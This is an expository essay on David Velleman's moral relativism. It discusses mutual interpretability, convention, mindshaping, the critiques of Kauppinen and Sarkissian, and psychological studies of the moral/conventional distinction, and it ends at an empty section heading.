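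Nobody can decide privately what counts as doing something well. A stranger watching the match will not understand the father unless he has some idea of what it is to entertain a child well. Doing a thing well also often has little to do with efficiency, as when someone decides how angry to get over an insult or how large a present to give a cousin. Velleman believes that no facts settle such questions independently of a sensibility that people have built up together. If the father's standards were entirely his own, he and his neighbours couldn't make sense of each other.

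Velleman thinks all agents are committed to making their behaviour their own doing, under whatever conception of agency their community has. He presents the aim of doing things well as Aristotle's conception of agency, not as an aim every agent has, and sets it beside Kant's conception, which centres on autonomy. The Balinese, as the anthropologist Clifford Geertz described them, did things well by doing them in a formal and beautiful way, even if they sometimes achieved less. The Sherpa of Nepal avoid discussing people's motives and explain conduct by roles. Among the Kaluli of Papua New Guinea, a man who has suffered a loss may stamp up and down the yard, shouting the details so that others will back his claim to redress. Velleman says that the man's reason for stamping is his loss, not a feeling of anger, and that stamping is how one enacts the part of an injured party.

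These cases complicate the earlier account of anger, in which people needed to find out what someone felt. They also pose a problem for *How We Get Along*, where agents aim to understand their actions as effects of their motives and habits. The Sherpa are obviously agents, yet Velleman thinks it would be odd if they had to understand themselves in terms their upbringing teaches them to avoid. In the later essay, explaining people by their beliefs and desires is therefore one way of interpreting them among others. If so, folk psychology may itself be something communities converge on.

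The essay ends with a puzzle about how agency began. People could hardly have aimed at being agents before they had any idea of agency, and it is hard to see how they could have got that idea before anyone had acted. Velleman answers that people first adopted a shared scheme for interpreting behaviour in order to be intelligible to one another, and became agents by shaping their behaviour to fit it. In the 2014 draft, he adds that they became committed to the scheme as a conception of agency only later. This reverses the order of *How We Get Along*, which begins with a man alone making sense of his own tears. If Velleman is right, the aim of being understood by others did not need to be derived from the aim of self-understanding, because it came first. But he offers this as a belief, without historical evidence, and people who have learned to act may no longer need the aim that first produced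 agency.

### Garfinkel's demonstrations

Sacks belonged to a school of sociologists who called themselves ethnomethodologists because they studied the methods people use to carry on everyday life. Harold Garfinkel founded the school, and his *Studies in Ethnomethodology* (1967) describes what happened when he sent students to disrupt ordinary dealings. He told some of them to start a normal conversation with a friend or acquaintance and then insist that the other person explain perfectly clear remarks. One student asked a woman in her car pool what she meant by saying she had had a flat tire. The woman looked stunned for a moment, then answered angrily that a flat tire was a flat tire and that the question was crazy.

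In another assignment, students had to behave at home as though they were lodgers for fifteen minutes to an hour. They were to be polite and formal, avoid anything personal and speak only when spoken to. Of forty-nine students, five refused and four reported that the attempt had failed, in two cases because the family treated it as a joke. In the other forty families, Garfinkel reported, relatives were bewildered and often angry. They asked the student whether he was ill or had lost his job, and came up with explanations such as overwork or a quarrel with a fiancée. They called the student selfish, nasty and rude, and some withdrew or told the rest of the family to leave him alone.

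Much of this fits Velleman's account. The relatives tried hard to find an interpretation, using the sort of reasons they might have had themselves, and some gave up on the interaction when they couldn't find one. But when a son asks his mother whether he may look in the refrigerator, the question has an obvious and hurtful reading, that he no longer regards her as family. She may be angry because she understands this message. Garfinkel didn't compare behaviour that is baffling but harmless with behaviour that is rude but easily understood, which would be necessary to tell the two explanations apart.

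He did not claim to have run experiments, either. He called his studies demonstrations and, borrowing a phrase from the philosopher Herbert Spiegelberg, "aids to a sluggish imagination". The students reported on their own relatives and presumably knew what their professor expected. There were no control groups, and every family had a child at a mid-twentieth-century American university. The demonstrations illustrate how much people take for granted, and how quickly they look for a reason when somebody departs from it. They can't show that people everywhere react this way, still less that a need for mutual intelligibility produced the customs.

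Another study in the same book creates a difficulty for Velleman. Garfinkel invited ten undergraduates to try a new kind of counselling. Each asked a series of questions about a personal problem, and a supposed counsellor in another room answered only yes or no. Garfinkel had fixed the answers beforehand with a table of random numbers, but the students made sense of them anyway. When two answers seemed to conflict, they looked for something the counsellor might have had in mind, and many found the advice helpful.

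Someone who wants others to read him correctly has to help them, even when interpreters are as charitable as this. A person with quite peculiar attitudes might be able to leave it to them to find some sense in what he did. But the students had a reason to persist that the woman in the car pool lacked, because they believed that someone training to be a counsellor was answering them. They also didn't understand anybody, since nobody had meant anything by the answers.

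### Convention

David Lewis showed in *Convention* (1969) how people can converge on a shared way of acting without making an agreement. In his example from Oberlin, Ohio, local telephone calls used to cut off without warning after three minutes. If both people rang back, both found the line engaged, and if both waited, the call did not resume. It became customary for the original caller to ring back, though it would have worked equally well for the other person to do so.

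On Lewis's definition, roughly, a regularity in how people behave in some recurring situation is a convention when the following are common knowledge among them:

- almost everyone conforms to it;
- almost everyone expects almost everyone else to conform;
- almost everyone prefers to conform, and prefers that others do, given that most people conform;
- there is an alternative regularity that they would have preferred to follow if most others had followed it.

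An invented example shows how this can produce convergence. In one town, people greet acquaintances with either a kiss on the cheek (way A) or a handshake (way B). Matching the other person's greeting is worth 1, and a mismatch is worth 0. For one reserved man, shaking hands is worth an extra *e* whatever the other person does. A share *p* of the people he meets offer a kiss.

If he kisses, he matches a share *p* of the time, so on average he gets *p*. If he shakes hands, he matches the rest of the time and also gets his extra *e*, so he gets (1 − *p*) + *e*. Kissing is better for him when

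*p* > (1 − *p*) + *e*, that is, when *p* > (1 + *e*)/2.

With *e* = 0.4, the threshold is 0.7, so he will give up his handshake once more than 70 per cent of the people he meets prefer to kiss.

| Share who kiss (*p*) | Value to him of kissing | Value to him of shaking hands |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.4 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.4 |

Suppose that everyone in town feels as he does. If they all kiss, a person who switches to handshakes drops from 1 to 0.4, and if they all shake hands, a person who switches to kissing drops from 1.4 to 0. Nobody gains by switching in either case, so both customs are stable, although everyone would be better off if they all shook hands. The custom the town ends up with depends on how many people start out with each. If 75 per cent kiss at first, the rest do better by joining them, and soon the whole town kisses.

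A man whose *e* is above 1 will never conform, because his threshold would be a share greater than 1 and *p* can't exceed 1. Even if everyone else in town kisses, he still prefers to shake hands.

The model assumes that both greetings already exist and that everybody recognises them. Velleman's notion of doables raises the earlier question of how a handshake became something one could offer. Matching does not explain how someone could hold out a hand before the gesture meant anything and have someone else understand it.

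In the model, a mismatch also counts as a failure, but people who know both greetings can often use different ones and still understand each other. When the reserved man holds out his hand in a town where most people kiss, everybody knows what he is doing and most can guess why. The need to be interpreted explains why a town has recognised greetings better than it explains why everyone should use the same one.

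Sarkissian's discussion of Confucian ritual helps show when sameness matters. He compares Velleman's doables with *li*, the rites and manners that early Confucians thought essential to a human life, and argues that any well-functioning morality must direct people to conserve their shared types of action. In one passage of the *Analects*, Confucius accepts silk ceremonial hats in place of the traditional hemp ones, but objects to people who bow at the top of the temple steps instead of at the bottom, as custom required. People bowed at the bottom to ask permission to go up, so those who waited until the top were presuming they had it. The new hats didn't change the ceremony's meaning, but moving the bow replaced a humble act with an arrogant one. An interest in being understood gives people reason to keep such distinctions clear, but little reason to care what the hats are made of.

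### Training people to be readable

In Velleman's account, people make themselves readable because they foresee how others will interpret them. Small children can't do this well, if at all, yet they pick up their community's ways very early. Victoria McGeer and Tadeusz Zawidzki propose a different mechanism, in which other people do much to make a person readable.

McGeer argues that folk psychology regulates people as well as describing them. If a woman says that a bridge is unsafe and then drives her children across it, her friends ask her what she thinks she is doing, rather than simply revising their theory of what she believes. Over the years, such challenges teach people to act as someone with their professed beliefs and desires ought to, which makes them easier to predict. Similarly, chess players can follow each other's moves because they have all learned to play the same game.

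Zawidzki's *Mindshaping* (2013) begins with the problem that led Davidson to charity: too many combinations of beliefs and desires fit anything a person does. Zawidzki concludes that people could never have become good at reading minds unless something had first made their minds alike. He suggests that imitation, teaching, conformity and the enforcement of norms did this, and he calls them collectively mindshaping. Unlike Velleman's agents, who accommodate their interpreters, Zawidzki's have mostly had long training before they think about being interpreted.

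The developmental evidence shows at least that young children are eager to receive this kind of training and to give it. Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten reported in 2005 that when an adult opened a transparent box after obviously useless tapping and poking, young children copied the useless steps, while chimpanzees tended to leave them out. Hannes Rakoczy, Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello, in *The Sources of Normativity* (2008), taught children a made-up game called "daxing". A puppet then said that it would dax but did something else with the equipment. Three-year-olds often objected, sometimes saying that this wasn't how the game went, even though the puppet had done them no harm.

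Patricia Kanngiesser and colleagues (2022), in *Children across societies enforce conventional norms but in culturally variable ways*, extended this work to 376 children aged five to eight from eight societies. The children learned the rules of a new sorting game and then watched another child play. In all eight societies, children intervened more often when the other child seemed to break the rules than when the other child followed them, though how often and how they intervened varied between societies. The interventions also predicted whether the other child adopted the observer's way of sorting. This is close to what Zawidzki's theory requires, because the correction seems to have changed the other child's behavior.

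But none of these children needed to correct anyone to understand him. Anyone could see how the child with the blocks was sorting them. The studies show that children enforce arbitrary rules and that the enforcement can work, but not that it evolved because it makes people easier to interpret. Children might enforce rules just as eagerly if the main benefit were to keep the group together or to mark who belonged to it.

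Cristina Bicchieri's distinction between descriptive and social norms helps compare the mechanisms. According to *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025), people follow a descriptive norm, such as a fashion, because they expect others to follow it, and a social norm, such as queuing, because they also believe that others think they ought to. Lewis's definition requires only expectations about what others will do and preferences that depend on them. McGeer and Zawidzki add the belief that others will hold one to the rule.

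How people treat nonconformists should therefore depend on which mechanism is at work. In the greeting example, the man who won't kiss loses some matches, and so do the people he meets, but nobody has to think any worse of him. On Velleman's account, people will stop dealing with someone they can't understand, but they should be fairly relaxed about someone whose reasons they know, even if they would never do the same. If mindshaping is at work, they will try to correct a nonconformist even when they understand him perfectly. Velleman does say in a note that punishing exceptions helps people coordinate. That gives the group a reason to punish someone it understands, but the reason comes from the benefits of coordination, not from any difficulty in interpreting him.

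Quakers in seventeenth-century England refused to take off their hats to magistrates. The magistrates knew why, because the Quakers told them that such honour was due only to God. The refusal was about as intelligible as a breach of custom can be, but courts still fined Quakers for it, including William Penn. This looks more like correction than like giving up on people one can't interpret. It may also have been a defence of rank, since letting a prisoner keep his hat on made a magistrate look less authoritative. The fines didn't work very well. For a convinced Quaker, the value of *e* on this matter was presumably far above 1. Yet Quakers refused honour in a shared way. They kept their hats on in the same situations and said "thee" to everyone regardless of rank, so others could soon recognise them as Quakers.

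## Whether local norms bind people or only coordinate them

A magistrate could have told William Penn that everybody in England took off his hat in court, and Penn could have agreed and asked what that had to do with him. Any custom seems open to this question. Mores include customs about forks and hemlines, and if a group eats fish with one fork and meat with another, that looks like just a fact about the group. Knowing it can help a guest avoid stares, but if she doesn't mind stares, it doesn't seem to give her any reason to pick up the right fork. Morality, by contrast, binds people even if they don't mind being stared at.

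Velleman takes this objection seriously and credits a version of it to Paul Boghossian. A relativist, as Velleman describes the view, thinks that calling an act wrong is like calling a man tall. He may be tall for one people and short for another, and it makes no sense to ask whether he is simply tall. In *Relativism about Morality*, Boghossian asks what an act could be wrong relative to. It could be wrong relative to the circumstances, since whether to tip a waiter or eat noisily depends on local customs. But this presupposes a universal norm, to tip where tipping is the custom, and relativists reject universal norms.

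The other possibility is that acts are right or wrong relative to a moral code. Then "it's right to educate girls" becomes "it's right to educate girls according to my code", while educating them is wrong according to the Taliban's code. Anyone can accept both statements, whatever they think about educating girls, because the statements only describe two codes. A father deciding whether to send his daughter to school can't learn from them what he should do. Boghossian concludes that this kind of relativism is indistinguishable from nihilism, the view that nothing is right or wrong.

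### "Straight ahead"

Velleman begins his answer with an example in which he is walking down Fifth Avenue in New York at noon on New Year's Day 2020 and asks a stranger the way to Washington Square. The stranger says it is straight ahead. Stated in full, the fact is that Washington Square lies straight ahead of David Velleman at noon on 1 January 2020. The full statement would be useless to him if he had forgotten his name and the date, whereas "straight ahead" would get him there even if he believed he was the novelist Edith Wharton and the year was 1920.

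Indexicals are words such as "I", "here" and "now", whose reference depends on who uses them, where and when. The philosopher John Perry argued that people need indexicals to act. Someone has to think that the square is ahead of *him*, *now*, before he can walk to it. Velleman thinks that moral statements work in the same way. When members of a community, such as the Mbuti of central Africa, say that something is wrong, they mean "wrong for us" but leave the "for us" unspoken. An anthropologist who writes that it is wrong for the Mbuti states the same fact. The members' own statement can guide them because it refers to them without naming them.

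Velleman can reply to Boghossian that adding "according to the code of the Taliban" does turn a moral claim into a report about that code. But people who live by a code don't usually mention it, just as the stranger on Fifth Avenue doesn't mention which way Velleman is facing.

The reply explains how a local fact could guide someone, but not what would make her follow it. "Straight ahead" guides a man who wants to reach Washington Square, but a man out for a stroll can understand it and still turn left. When a host says that we use the small fork for fish, the dinner guest knows who "we" are, and she can still ask why she should use it. Velleman therefore has to say what would lead her to follow the norm, as wanting to reach the square leads the first man to go straight ahead.

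### Reasons and weight

A relativist's answer also has to let the community determine what counts as a reason for what, without making the community part of the reason. Velleman illustrates this with shelter, which in his example the Kikuyu of Kenya would build as huts and the Mbuti as lean-tos. For a relativist, the need for shelter must by itself be a complete reason for a Kikuyu to build a hut and for an Mbuti to build a lean-to. If the reason were instead needing shelter *and being a Kikuyu*, an Mbuti could also accept that this is a reason to build a hut, so the norm would again be one for everyone.

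A relativist also cannot say that the two communities just have different methods of reasoning, because those methods would be further customs, and one could ask again why anybody should follow them. Velleman needs a relation between reasons and actions that is the same everywhere but favours different actions in different places.

His model is weight. A rock released on Earth falls. If an astronaut releases one far from any planet, it floats beside her, and no direction there is down. "Down" is just the direction in which gravity pulls things, and there is no down without gravity. That direction differs between London and Sydney, although the force is the same.

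In Velleman's comparison, reasons have weight only where a force acts on people, just as a rock is weightless in space. He calls this force normativity, and the direction in which it draws people "to be adopted". The force comes from the drive to be mutually interpretable, and a community's mores give it a direction. Without that drive, everything is "normatively weightless".

One might object that people ought to be moved by what is right, and that being interpretable is an arbitrary thing to care about instead. Velleman replies that people interpret an action by looking for the reasons behind it, so whatever makes someone responsive to reasons also makes him responsive to the considerations others use to interpret him. A critic can reply that interpreters look for those considerations because they already were reasons. Velleman rejects that order of explanation. He asks why, if some things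 simply ought to be admired, people agree about them within a community but differ so much between communities.

The comparison with gravity fails because gravity pulls equally on everyone in the same place, while the drive to live with others varies in strength. Suppose that a sociable young man and his reclusive aunt live in the same village, where people think it wrong to open other people's letters. If the norm got its force from the drive, the aunt would have less reason than her nephew to follow it. Sarkissian, who owes the point to Sandeep Sreekumar, grants that the drive may give people some reason to follow their mores, but doubts that it gives them the "complete and compelling" reasons that Velleman says morality requires. Velleman can reply that anyone who responds to reasons must have the drive. That would show that the aunt has it, but not that it is strong enough to outweigh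 her curiosity about a neighbor's letter.

The same force also acts on table manners. Sarkissian infers that on Velleman's account morals and mores differ only in degree, and he thinks Velleman accepts this, since Velleman declines to define morality. Sarkissian finds the same blurred boundary in the Confucian *li*, a word that covers morals as well as rites and manners. He quotes Henry Rosemont, who imagined a philosopher complaining that Confucius couldn't tell lying from slurping soup. Rosemont replied that a man can slurp so loudly that his companions lose their appetites, and that it then becomes harder to say whether he is boorish or immoral. His point about slurping is fair, but it doesn't explain why secretly opening someone's letters, which spoils nobody's appetite, is worse.

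### A community that admires the rich

Velleman develops the theory using an imaginary community whose members admire people for their wealth. When they call a millionaire "the sort of person we admire", they are saying that she is admirable. They have converged on this attitude because it helps them to know whom their neighbours look up to and how people will behave toward the rich.

People can object in several ways to a norm of admiring the rich. One dissenter points to rich people whom nobody admires and poor people whom everybody does, which starts an argument about whether wealth was ever what people admired. Another says that others may admire millionaires, but he admires a different sort of person. His neighbours can ask what he hopes to learn from such people, or what he feels he lacks when he compares himself with them. A more radical dissenter says that her neighbours all admire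 the wrong sort of person. She has to explain what makes the rich uninteresting or bad role models, and if she adds that her neighbours want the wrong kind of role model, they will ask what is wrong with that kind.

All of these people can win, but Velleman thinks they can only if the questions eventually lead to an attitude that is ordinary in the community. Otherwise the attempt at justification "will fall flat". The remaining dissenter, who says, "Hell, I just don't admire her," doesn't need any ordinary attitude, but he gives up justifying himself.

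So wealth is a presumptive reason for admiration there, but the fact that people there admire the rich is not itself the reason. Velleman returns to the example of directions to explain this. "Heading south on Fifth Avenue" describes the perspective from which "straight ahead" is correct, but adding it to the directions doesn't improve them. Similarly, he says, the residents of Greenwich Village have reason to admire Hannah Arendt because she was a widely cited scholar. Their admiration for scholars is only the frame of reference within which scholarship counts as a reason.

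The example of the dissenters shows that Velleman's relativism is much less conformist than the objection about forks suggests. A community's attitudes are numerous and don't all fit together, so someone can usually use some of them to criticise others. Yet in the example, failing to persuade one's neighbours is the same as lacking a good reason. Kauppinen thinks that people who give reasons are trying to do more than persuade their neighbours. They hope that any reasonable person would accept what they say, even if most of the people around them don't count as reasonable. He supports this with Jürgen Habermas's view that claims to validity reach beyond any particular community. If Arendt is admirable for her insight into modern politics, on Kauppinen's view that insight is a reason for anyone to admire her, including people who have no interest in it.

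### *Lozh* and *vranyo*

Velleman also denies that communities with different moralities contradict each other, partly because reasons are perspectival and partly because communities have different doables.

Russian distinguishes *lozh*, an out-and-out lie, from *vranyo*, which has no English equivalent. Velleman quotes a writer who heard a Soviet visitor in England tell his host that a son of an émigré they both knew had gone back to Moscow, changed his name and published a book. The visitor even gave the book's exact title. The host, a close friend of the family, knew that every word was untrue but kept a straight face, as the convention required. Someone who tells *vranyo* doesn't quite expect to be believed, but he relies on his listener not to expose him and prefers an appreciative audience to a gullible one.

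Velleman's argument runs roughly like this:

1. People can disagree about what one may do only if they agree about what there is to do.
2. Each community constructs its own set of things to do.
3. Where *vranyo* is one of them, lying and telling the truth are not quite the same choices as they are for English speakers.
4. So when English speakers and Russians seem to disagree about untruthfulness, they are not answering the same question.

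Velleman adds a Javanese practice that Geertz described. A man sees his neighbour set off to the south, but when the neighbour's son asks where his father went, the man says he doesn't know. He has no particular reason to say this, and by local standards he doesn't need one. An American who says he should have told the truth is relying on her own idea of truth-telling, which may not be an obvious option in Java. If she instead compares his answer with the other things a Javanese could have said, she is arguing as one Javanese with another. Velleman thinks that once she understands the whole web of practices, she can only be relieved or sorry that she isn't Javanese.

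He prefers this argument to the idea of faultless disagreement, in which two people contradict each other and neither is mistaken. He considers faultless disagreement impossible, and he says relativism doesn't need it if the two sides have no common question to answer.

Kauppinen points out that a Russian can intentionally mislead someone to gain an advantage. Someone who thinks lying is wrong everywhere will care about that, but will have little objection to a harmless story about an émigré's son. Some but not all *vranyo* has the features that make lies wrong, and the same is true of *lozh*. Velleman also accepts that people can learn to understand the concepts of other communities, so Kauppinen thinks they should be able to work out where they disagree, even if it takes effort.

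A car dealer in Moscow might wind back the mileage on an old Volvo and sell it to a Norwegian, who returns a week later in a rage. If the dealer says that it was only *vranyo*, the Norwegian can answer that *vranyo* isn't meant to cost the listener four thousand euros. They would then be disagreeing about what *vranyo* permits.

People can object to an action under a description that the agent never thought of. A farmer can pollute a river without having the concept of pollution, and the people downstream can still complain. Velleman might say that "misleading someone for gain" is a category that outsiders impose, like locomotion, and not something the dealer set out to do, but people could still object to the dealer's action under that description. The argument from doables is convincing for practices whose point exists only within a way of life, such as *vranyo*. It is much weaker when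 one person takes another's money or cuts another's body. In the central chapter of his book, Velleman allows that a community that practises female circumcision (his term) and one that rejects it have a practical disagreement about how to treat young women. He denies only that there is one proposition that the first accepts and the second rejects.

### "Not wrong for them"

Kauppinen also objects to the idea that moral statements contain an unspoken "for us". He says he has known Finns who are guided by the thought that a Finn doesn't lie, even though it names the community openly. Velleman can easily accommodate this. He says that the long version of the directions would help anyone who knew himself to be David Velleman and knew that it was noon on that day. Finns generally know that they are Finns, so a thought that names Finns can guide them too.

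Kauppinen's next objection is more serious. To act on a norm, a person has to think that *she* ought to do something. This makes guidance indexical, but it requires only the indexical "I", not "we". She may think that she ought not to torture prisoners because she thinks that nobody ought to. His example is the remark that torture is wrong, but it's not wrong for ISIS to torture. The second half seems to contradict the first, which it wouldn't if the first half meant only that torture is wrong for us.

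A woman can say that Washington Square is straight ahead of her but behind the people walking toward her, and nobody will think she has changed her mind. If moral statements depended on perspective as directions do, the remark about torture should sound just as innocent.

Velleman could answer that ordinary speakers are wrong about what their statements amount to. Before Einstein, everyone thought that two distant events were either simultaneous or not. In fact simultaneity depends on a frame of reference, but the mistake didn't stop people from arriving for lunch at the same time. Moral speech might similarly work well enough even if speakers misunderstand it. This is a respectable position, but the wealth example relies on readers recognising their own practice, in which people justify attitudes by showing that they are ordinary. If people are badly mistaken about what they are doing when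 they make moral claims, their practice is poor evidence for Velleman's theory too.

Relativists who dislike the tolerance in "it's not wrong for them" can reply differently. *How to be a relativist* distinguishes tolerant from intolerant relativism. It concedes that many standard arguments have force against the tolerant kind but claims that they fail against the intolerant kind. An intolerant relativist might hear the remark about ISIS as a proposal to leave the torturers alone, and reject it for that reason. The remark would then sound wrong because of what it recommends, not because morality is the same for everyone.

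Velleman grants that Westerners have reason to abominate female circumcision, but he says they can't tell a Kikuyu mother that she has reason not to have it done to her daughter unless they can find that reason in the Kikuyu way of life. The Kikuyu may well have such reasons, and talking with them may bring them out, but nobody can assume it. Kauppinen replies that, for a universalist, the reason comes from the girls' suffering and not from either way of life. Velleman can't accept this without giving up his theory, because he holds that suffering, like anything else, has weight as a reason only within a frame of reference.

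Kauppinen also doubts that showing something to be ordinary ever justifies it. Perhaps the ordinary way of arresting black people is brutal, he says, and the ordinary way is itself the problem. Doing something well means serving the purpose of the activity, which the ordinary way may fail to do. He thinks Velleman can accommodate this example as long as the purpose is something people ordinarily want. Most people want the police to keep them safe, so a critic can appeal to that shared wish to argue against the ordinary way of making arrests, as the more radical dissenter did against the admiration of wealth. If a community ordinarily wanted its police to terrorise people, this critic would have nothing to appeal to.

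The men whom the police arrest are also part of the city, and presumably they don't want to be terrorised. Velleman writes as if communities were well defined and everyone belonged to exactly one of them. In a note he calls both assumptions false but useful. Here they obscure the key question of whose attitudes determine what is ordinary. If the police and the people they arrest have different answers, Velleman's theory needs a way to decide whether they form one community or two.

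### Universal and ubiquitous norms

Velleman's own theory might seem to contain norms for everyone, since he holds that people everywhere should practise charity and generosity. He replies by borrowing the philosopher Sharon Street's distinction between universal norms, which hold independently of any perspective, and ubiquitous norms, which hold within every perspective, but separately in each.

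By comparison, suppose every country has a statute against burglary. Burglary is then illegal everywhere, but no world statute forbids it, so a country could repeal its own without breaking a higher one. Velleman's example is the incest taboo. People call it a human universal, but they don't usually mean that a community without it would be violating some further rule.

He holds that no practical norm is universal. Charity and generosity are ubiquitous, and necessarily so, because the drive that creates a frame of reference also calls for them. Moral norms don't have this status, and that is what makes him a moral relativist. (He does think that every way of life will be recognisably moral in some form, which is a separate claim about what mores contain.)

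The distinction between universal and necessarily ubiquitous norms is coherent, but it helps less with the question of binding force than it may seem to. If everyone who has any reasons at all is subject to charity and generosity, then in practice nobody with reasons can escape them. A universalist might be content with a moral norm that had the same status. The two sides then disagree about whether any moral norm is necessarily ubiquitous, and a relativist can't settle that by pointing out that none is universal.

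### A standard for ways of life

Unlike many relativists, Velleman thinks that one way of life can be better than another independently of anyone's point of view. He argues that communities develop ways of life so that their members can make sense of one another, and that some ways of life serve this purpose better than others. A community is more advanced the better its members have converged on reasons for acting and feeling, and the better those reasons help them to understand themselves as human beings. He insists that this isn't a moral standard, because he thinks there is no true morality for a community to get closer to.

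The standard also doesn't give anyone a reason to adopt foreign ways. Velleman says that even if the Western way of life is more advanced, it can't provide reasons to people who live by another. A community can have reason to change only if the change would make sense to its members, and what makes sense to them depends on what they are already like.

In two hypothetical villages, people find it hard to tell when a widow is ready for company again. In one, widows wear black, and the villagers begin to expect a grey scarf after the first year as a sign of readiness. In the other, widows stay indoors, and the villagers begin to expect an open window. Both villages have improved by Velleman's standard without becoming more alike, and neither would have gained by copying the other. Velleman describes such change as path-dependent. He allows that travel and communication may one day produce a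 single global way of life, but which one would still depend on where people began.

A standard that isn't moral can rank communities in morally awkward ways. Tudor England had laws about who could wear velvet and purple silk, which made it easy to see how to treat a stranger. This is harder to tell in a modern city where a billionaire may dress like a student. Velleman might reply that the Tudor arrangement did worse on the other part of his standard, if it required people to understand themselves as inferior when nothing in their nature supported this. That reply is plausible, but it makes the standard much harder to apply. He admits that one can't "eyeball" communities to see which does better. People have to find out by living a way of life, which he calls a collective experiment in living.

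Sarkissian doubts that interpretability is enough to rank ways of life. In his imagined dialogue between Velleman and Confucius, Confucius says that people want to understand one another because they want to live together. A good way of life should therefore also help them stay together when they disagree, which Confucius calls harmonising. Neighbours may understand each other very well and still feud. If Sarkissian is right, Velleman ranks ways of life by only one of the things that help people live together.

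### Would it still be wrong if the practice changed?

To study whether people regard norms as more than local arrangements, psychologists describe an act to someone who thinks it wrong and ask whether it would still be wrong if there were no rule against it, if an authority allowed it, or if people elsewhere did it all the time. Elliot Turiel and his colleagues call a rule conventional if the person says the act would no longer be wrong, and moral if they say it still would be. On Velleman's account, norms about forks and norms about violence get their force from the same source, so one might not expect people to distinguish sharply between them.

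Larry Nucci and Turiel (1978), in *Social Interactions and the Development of Social Concepts in Preschool Children*, observed ten preschools and questioned children about incidents they had just witnessed. The children's judgments of whether an incident was moral or conventional agreed with the researchers' classification. When one child hurt another, both children and adults reacted, usually by talking about the injury. When a child broke a school rule, such as one about where to sit, almost all the reactions came from adults. Judith Smetana (1981), in *Preschool Children's Conceptions of Moral and Social Rules*, showed pictures of ten misdeeds to forty-four children between two and a half and nearly five years old. The children thought the moral misdeeds were more serious than the conventional ones and were more likely to say the moral ones would be wrong even without a rule.

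Nucci later put such questions to Amish teenagers, who took religious rules very seriously. All of them said working on Sunday would be acceptable if God had made no rule against it, but more than 80 per cent said hitting people would still be wrong without such a rule.

These findings count against the view that all norms are conventions. Velleman doesn't hold that view, but the findings are awkward for him too, since the children say hitting is wrong because it hurts, not because people who hit are hard to understand. Their explanation is closer to Kauppinen's remark about the suffering of the girls. Velleman could reply that the children are speaking from within a frame of reference in which pain counts, and naturally don't mention the frame. He could add that human beings can't help disliking pain, so a child would find it hard even to imagine a community indifferent to hitting. Both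 replies are reasonable, but they commit him to saying that the children correctly name the reason without knowing where its force comes from.

Other researchers have found that people don't separate morality from convention where Turiel did. For *Culture and Moral Development* (1987), Richard Shweder, Manamohan Mahapatra and Joan Miller asked people in Chicago and in Bhubaneswar, a temple city in eastern India, to judge thirty-nine kinds of conduct. Brahmin children of about eight thought the worst was for an eldest son to get a haircut and eat chicken the day after his father died. Turiel and his colleagues replied that many Hindus believe such behaviour harms the father's soul. If so, the children in Bhubaneswar may have been judging harm, as American children do, and disagreed with them only about what causes it.

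That reply works less well for acts that people admit are harmless. Jonathan Haidt, Silvia Koller and Maria Dias (1993) told 360 people in Brazil and the United States about such acts, including a family eating its pet dog after a car had killed it. Many, especially poorer people, said this would be wrong even in a country where it was customary. Well-off American students mostly said it was up to the family. Shaun Nichols (2002), in *Norms with Feeling*, found that disgust can lead people to judge breaches of table manners in a similar way. His subjects tended to think a dinner guest shouldn't spit in his glass before drinking from it, even if the host had said it was all right. So some rules of etiquette pass Turiel's test for morality, which fits Rosemont's remark about the soup and Sarkissian's view that the boundary is blurred.

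Rules against harm can also fail the test. Daniel Kelly, Stephen Stich and colleagues (2007), in *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction*, asked people about a ship's officer who whips a sailor for being drunk on watch. Roughly half accepted the whipping if it happened three hundred years ago, when the practice was common at sea, but only a small minority accepted it on a modern ship. So for many respondents, whether the whipping was wrong depended partly on the practice of the time. Paulo Sousa, Colin Holbrook and Jared Piazza (2009), in *The Morality of Harm*, ran a modified version of the study and asked people to explain their answers. People who thought an act unjust as well as harmful mostly continued to condemn it whatever the authorities allowed. This suggests that some people accepted the old whipping because they saw it as a fair punishment under rules the sailor had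 agreed to.

Daniel Fessler and colleagues (2015) studied this question in seven societies, five of them small-scale. People generally judged wrongdoing less severely if it had happened long ago or far away, or if a local authority had approved of it. Piazza and Sousa replied that judging an act less severely is not the same as finding it acceptable, and that most people who had called an act wrong continued to call it wrong. The two descriptions are compatible. A changed verdict would fit Velleman's theory better than a milder one, since he thinks the old reasons have no weight at all for people who live by other mores.

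*Folk Moral Relativism* (2011), by Sarkissian, John Park and colleagues, examined directly whether two communities can disagree, which none of these studies did. Students read about a man who stabs a passer-by to test a new knife. They were told that two individuals had judged the stabbing differently, and were asked whether at least one of them must be mistaken. They mostly thought so when both came from their own culture. They were less sure when one belonged to an isolated warrior tribe in the Amazon, and less sure still when one was an extraterrestrial who cared only about increasing the number of pentagons in the universe. These answers are closer to Velleman's view than Kauppinen's example about torture would suggest. But the students gave them only when one of the individuals was very different from themselves, and people who say that torture is wrong probably don't have such individuals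 in mind.

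## Whether shared ways of acting tend to be moral

No known human community lives like the extraterrestrial who cared only about pentagons. Communities disagree about whom to admire and when lying is acceptable, but a visitor can usually tell which of their rules make up their morality, even if she finds it repellent. Velleman thinks this is not a coincidence. Step 5 of his argument is that the ways of acting people develop in order to understand one another tend to be moral. He gives several reasons for this, some of which have much more to do with understanding than others.

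### Attitudes people can't help sharing

People can't make themselves interpretable by converging on just any attitudes, because human nature already determines some of them. In the central chapter of *Foundations for Moral Relativism*, Velleman says, for example, that human beings dislike pain, separation and frustration, and like pleasure, company and exercising a skill fluently. They also take an interest in faces, and at first they dislike snakes, blood and the dark. A village could not converge on welcoming toothache, because the villagers would still wince and nobody could interpret the wincing as pleasure.

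Human nature also gives each attitude its own effects on behaviour. Someone who admires a person tends to copy him, defer to him and approve of what he says. Suppose the people of a town began to admire swindlers but still hated being cheated. They would defer to a swindler and also be angry at him for cheating them, and their friends would have trouble working out what they felt. Velleman expects people to move away from such combinations, toward attitudes that fit the others they share.

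This makes it likely that people everywhere will have customs concerning pain, hunger and separation, but it doesn't settle whose pain they will care about. Spectators at a Roman arena disliked being hurt as much as anyone and knew that the gladiators did too, and this knowledge was part of the excitement. Their cheering was easy to understand. People would also have most of the attitudes on Velleman's list whether or not anybody needed to interpret them.

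### Rowers and sofa movers

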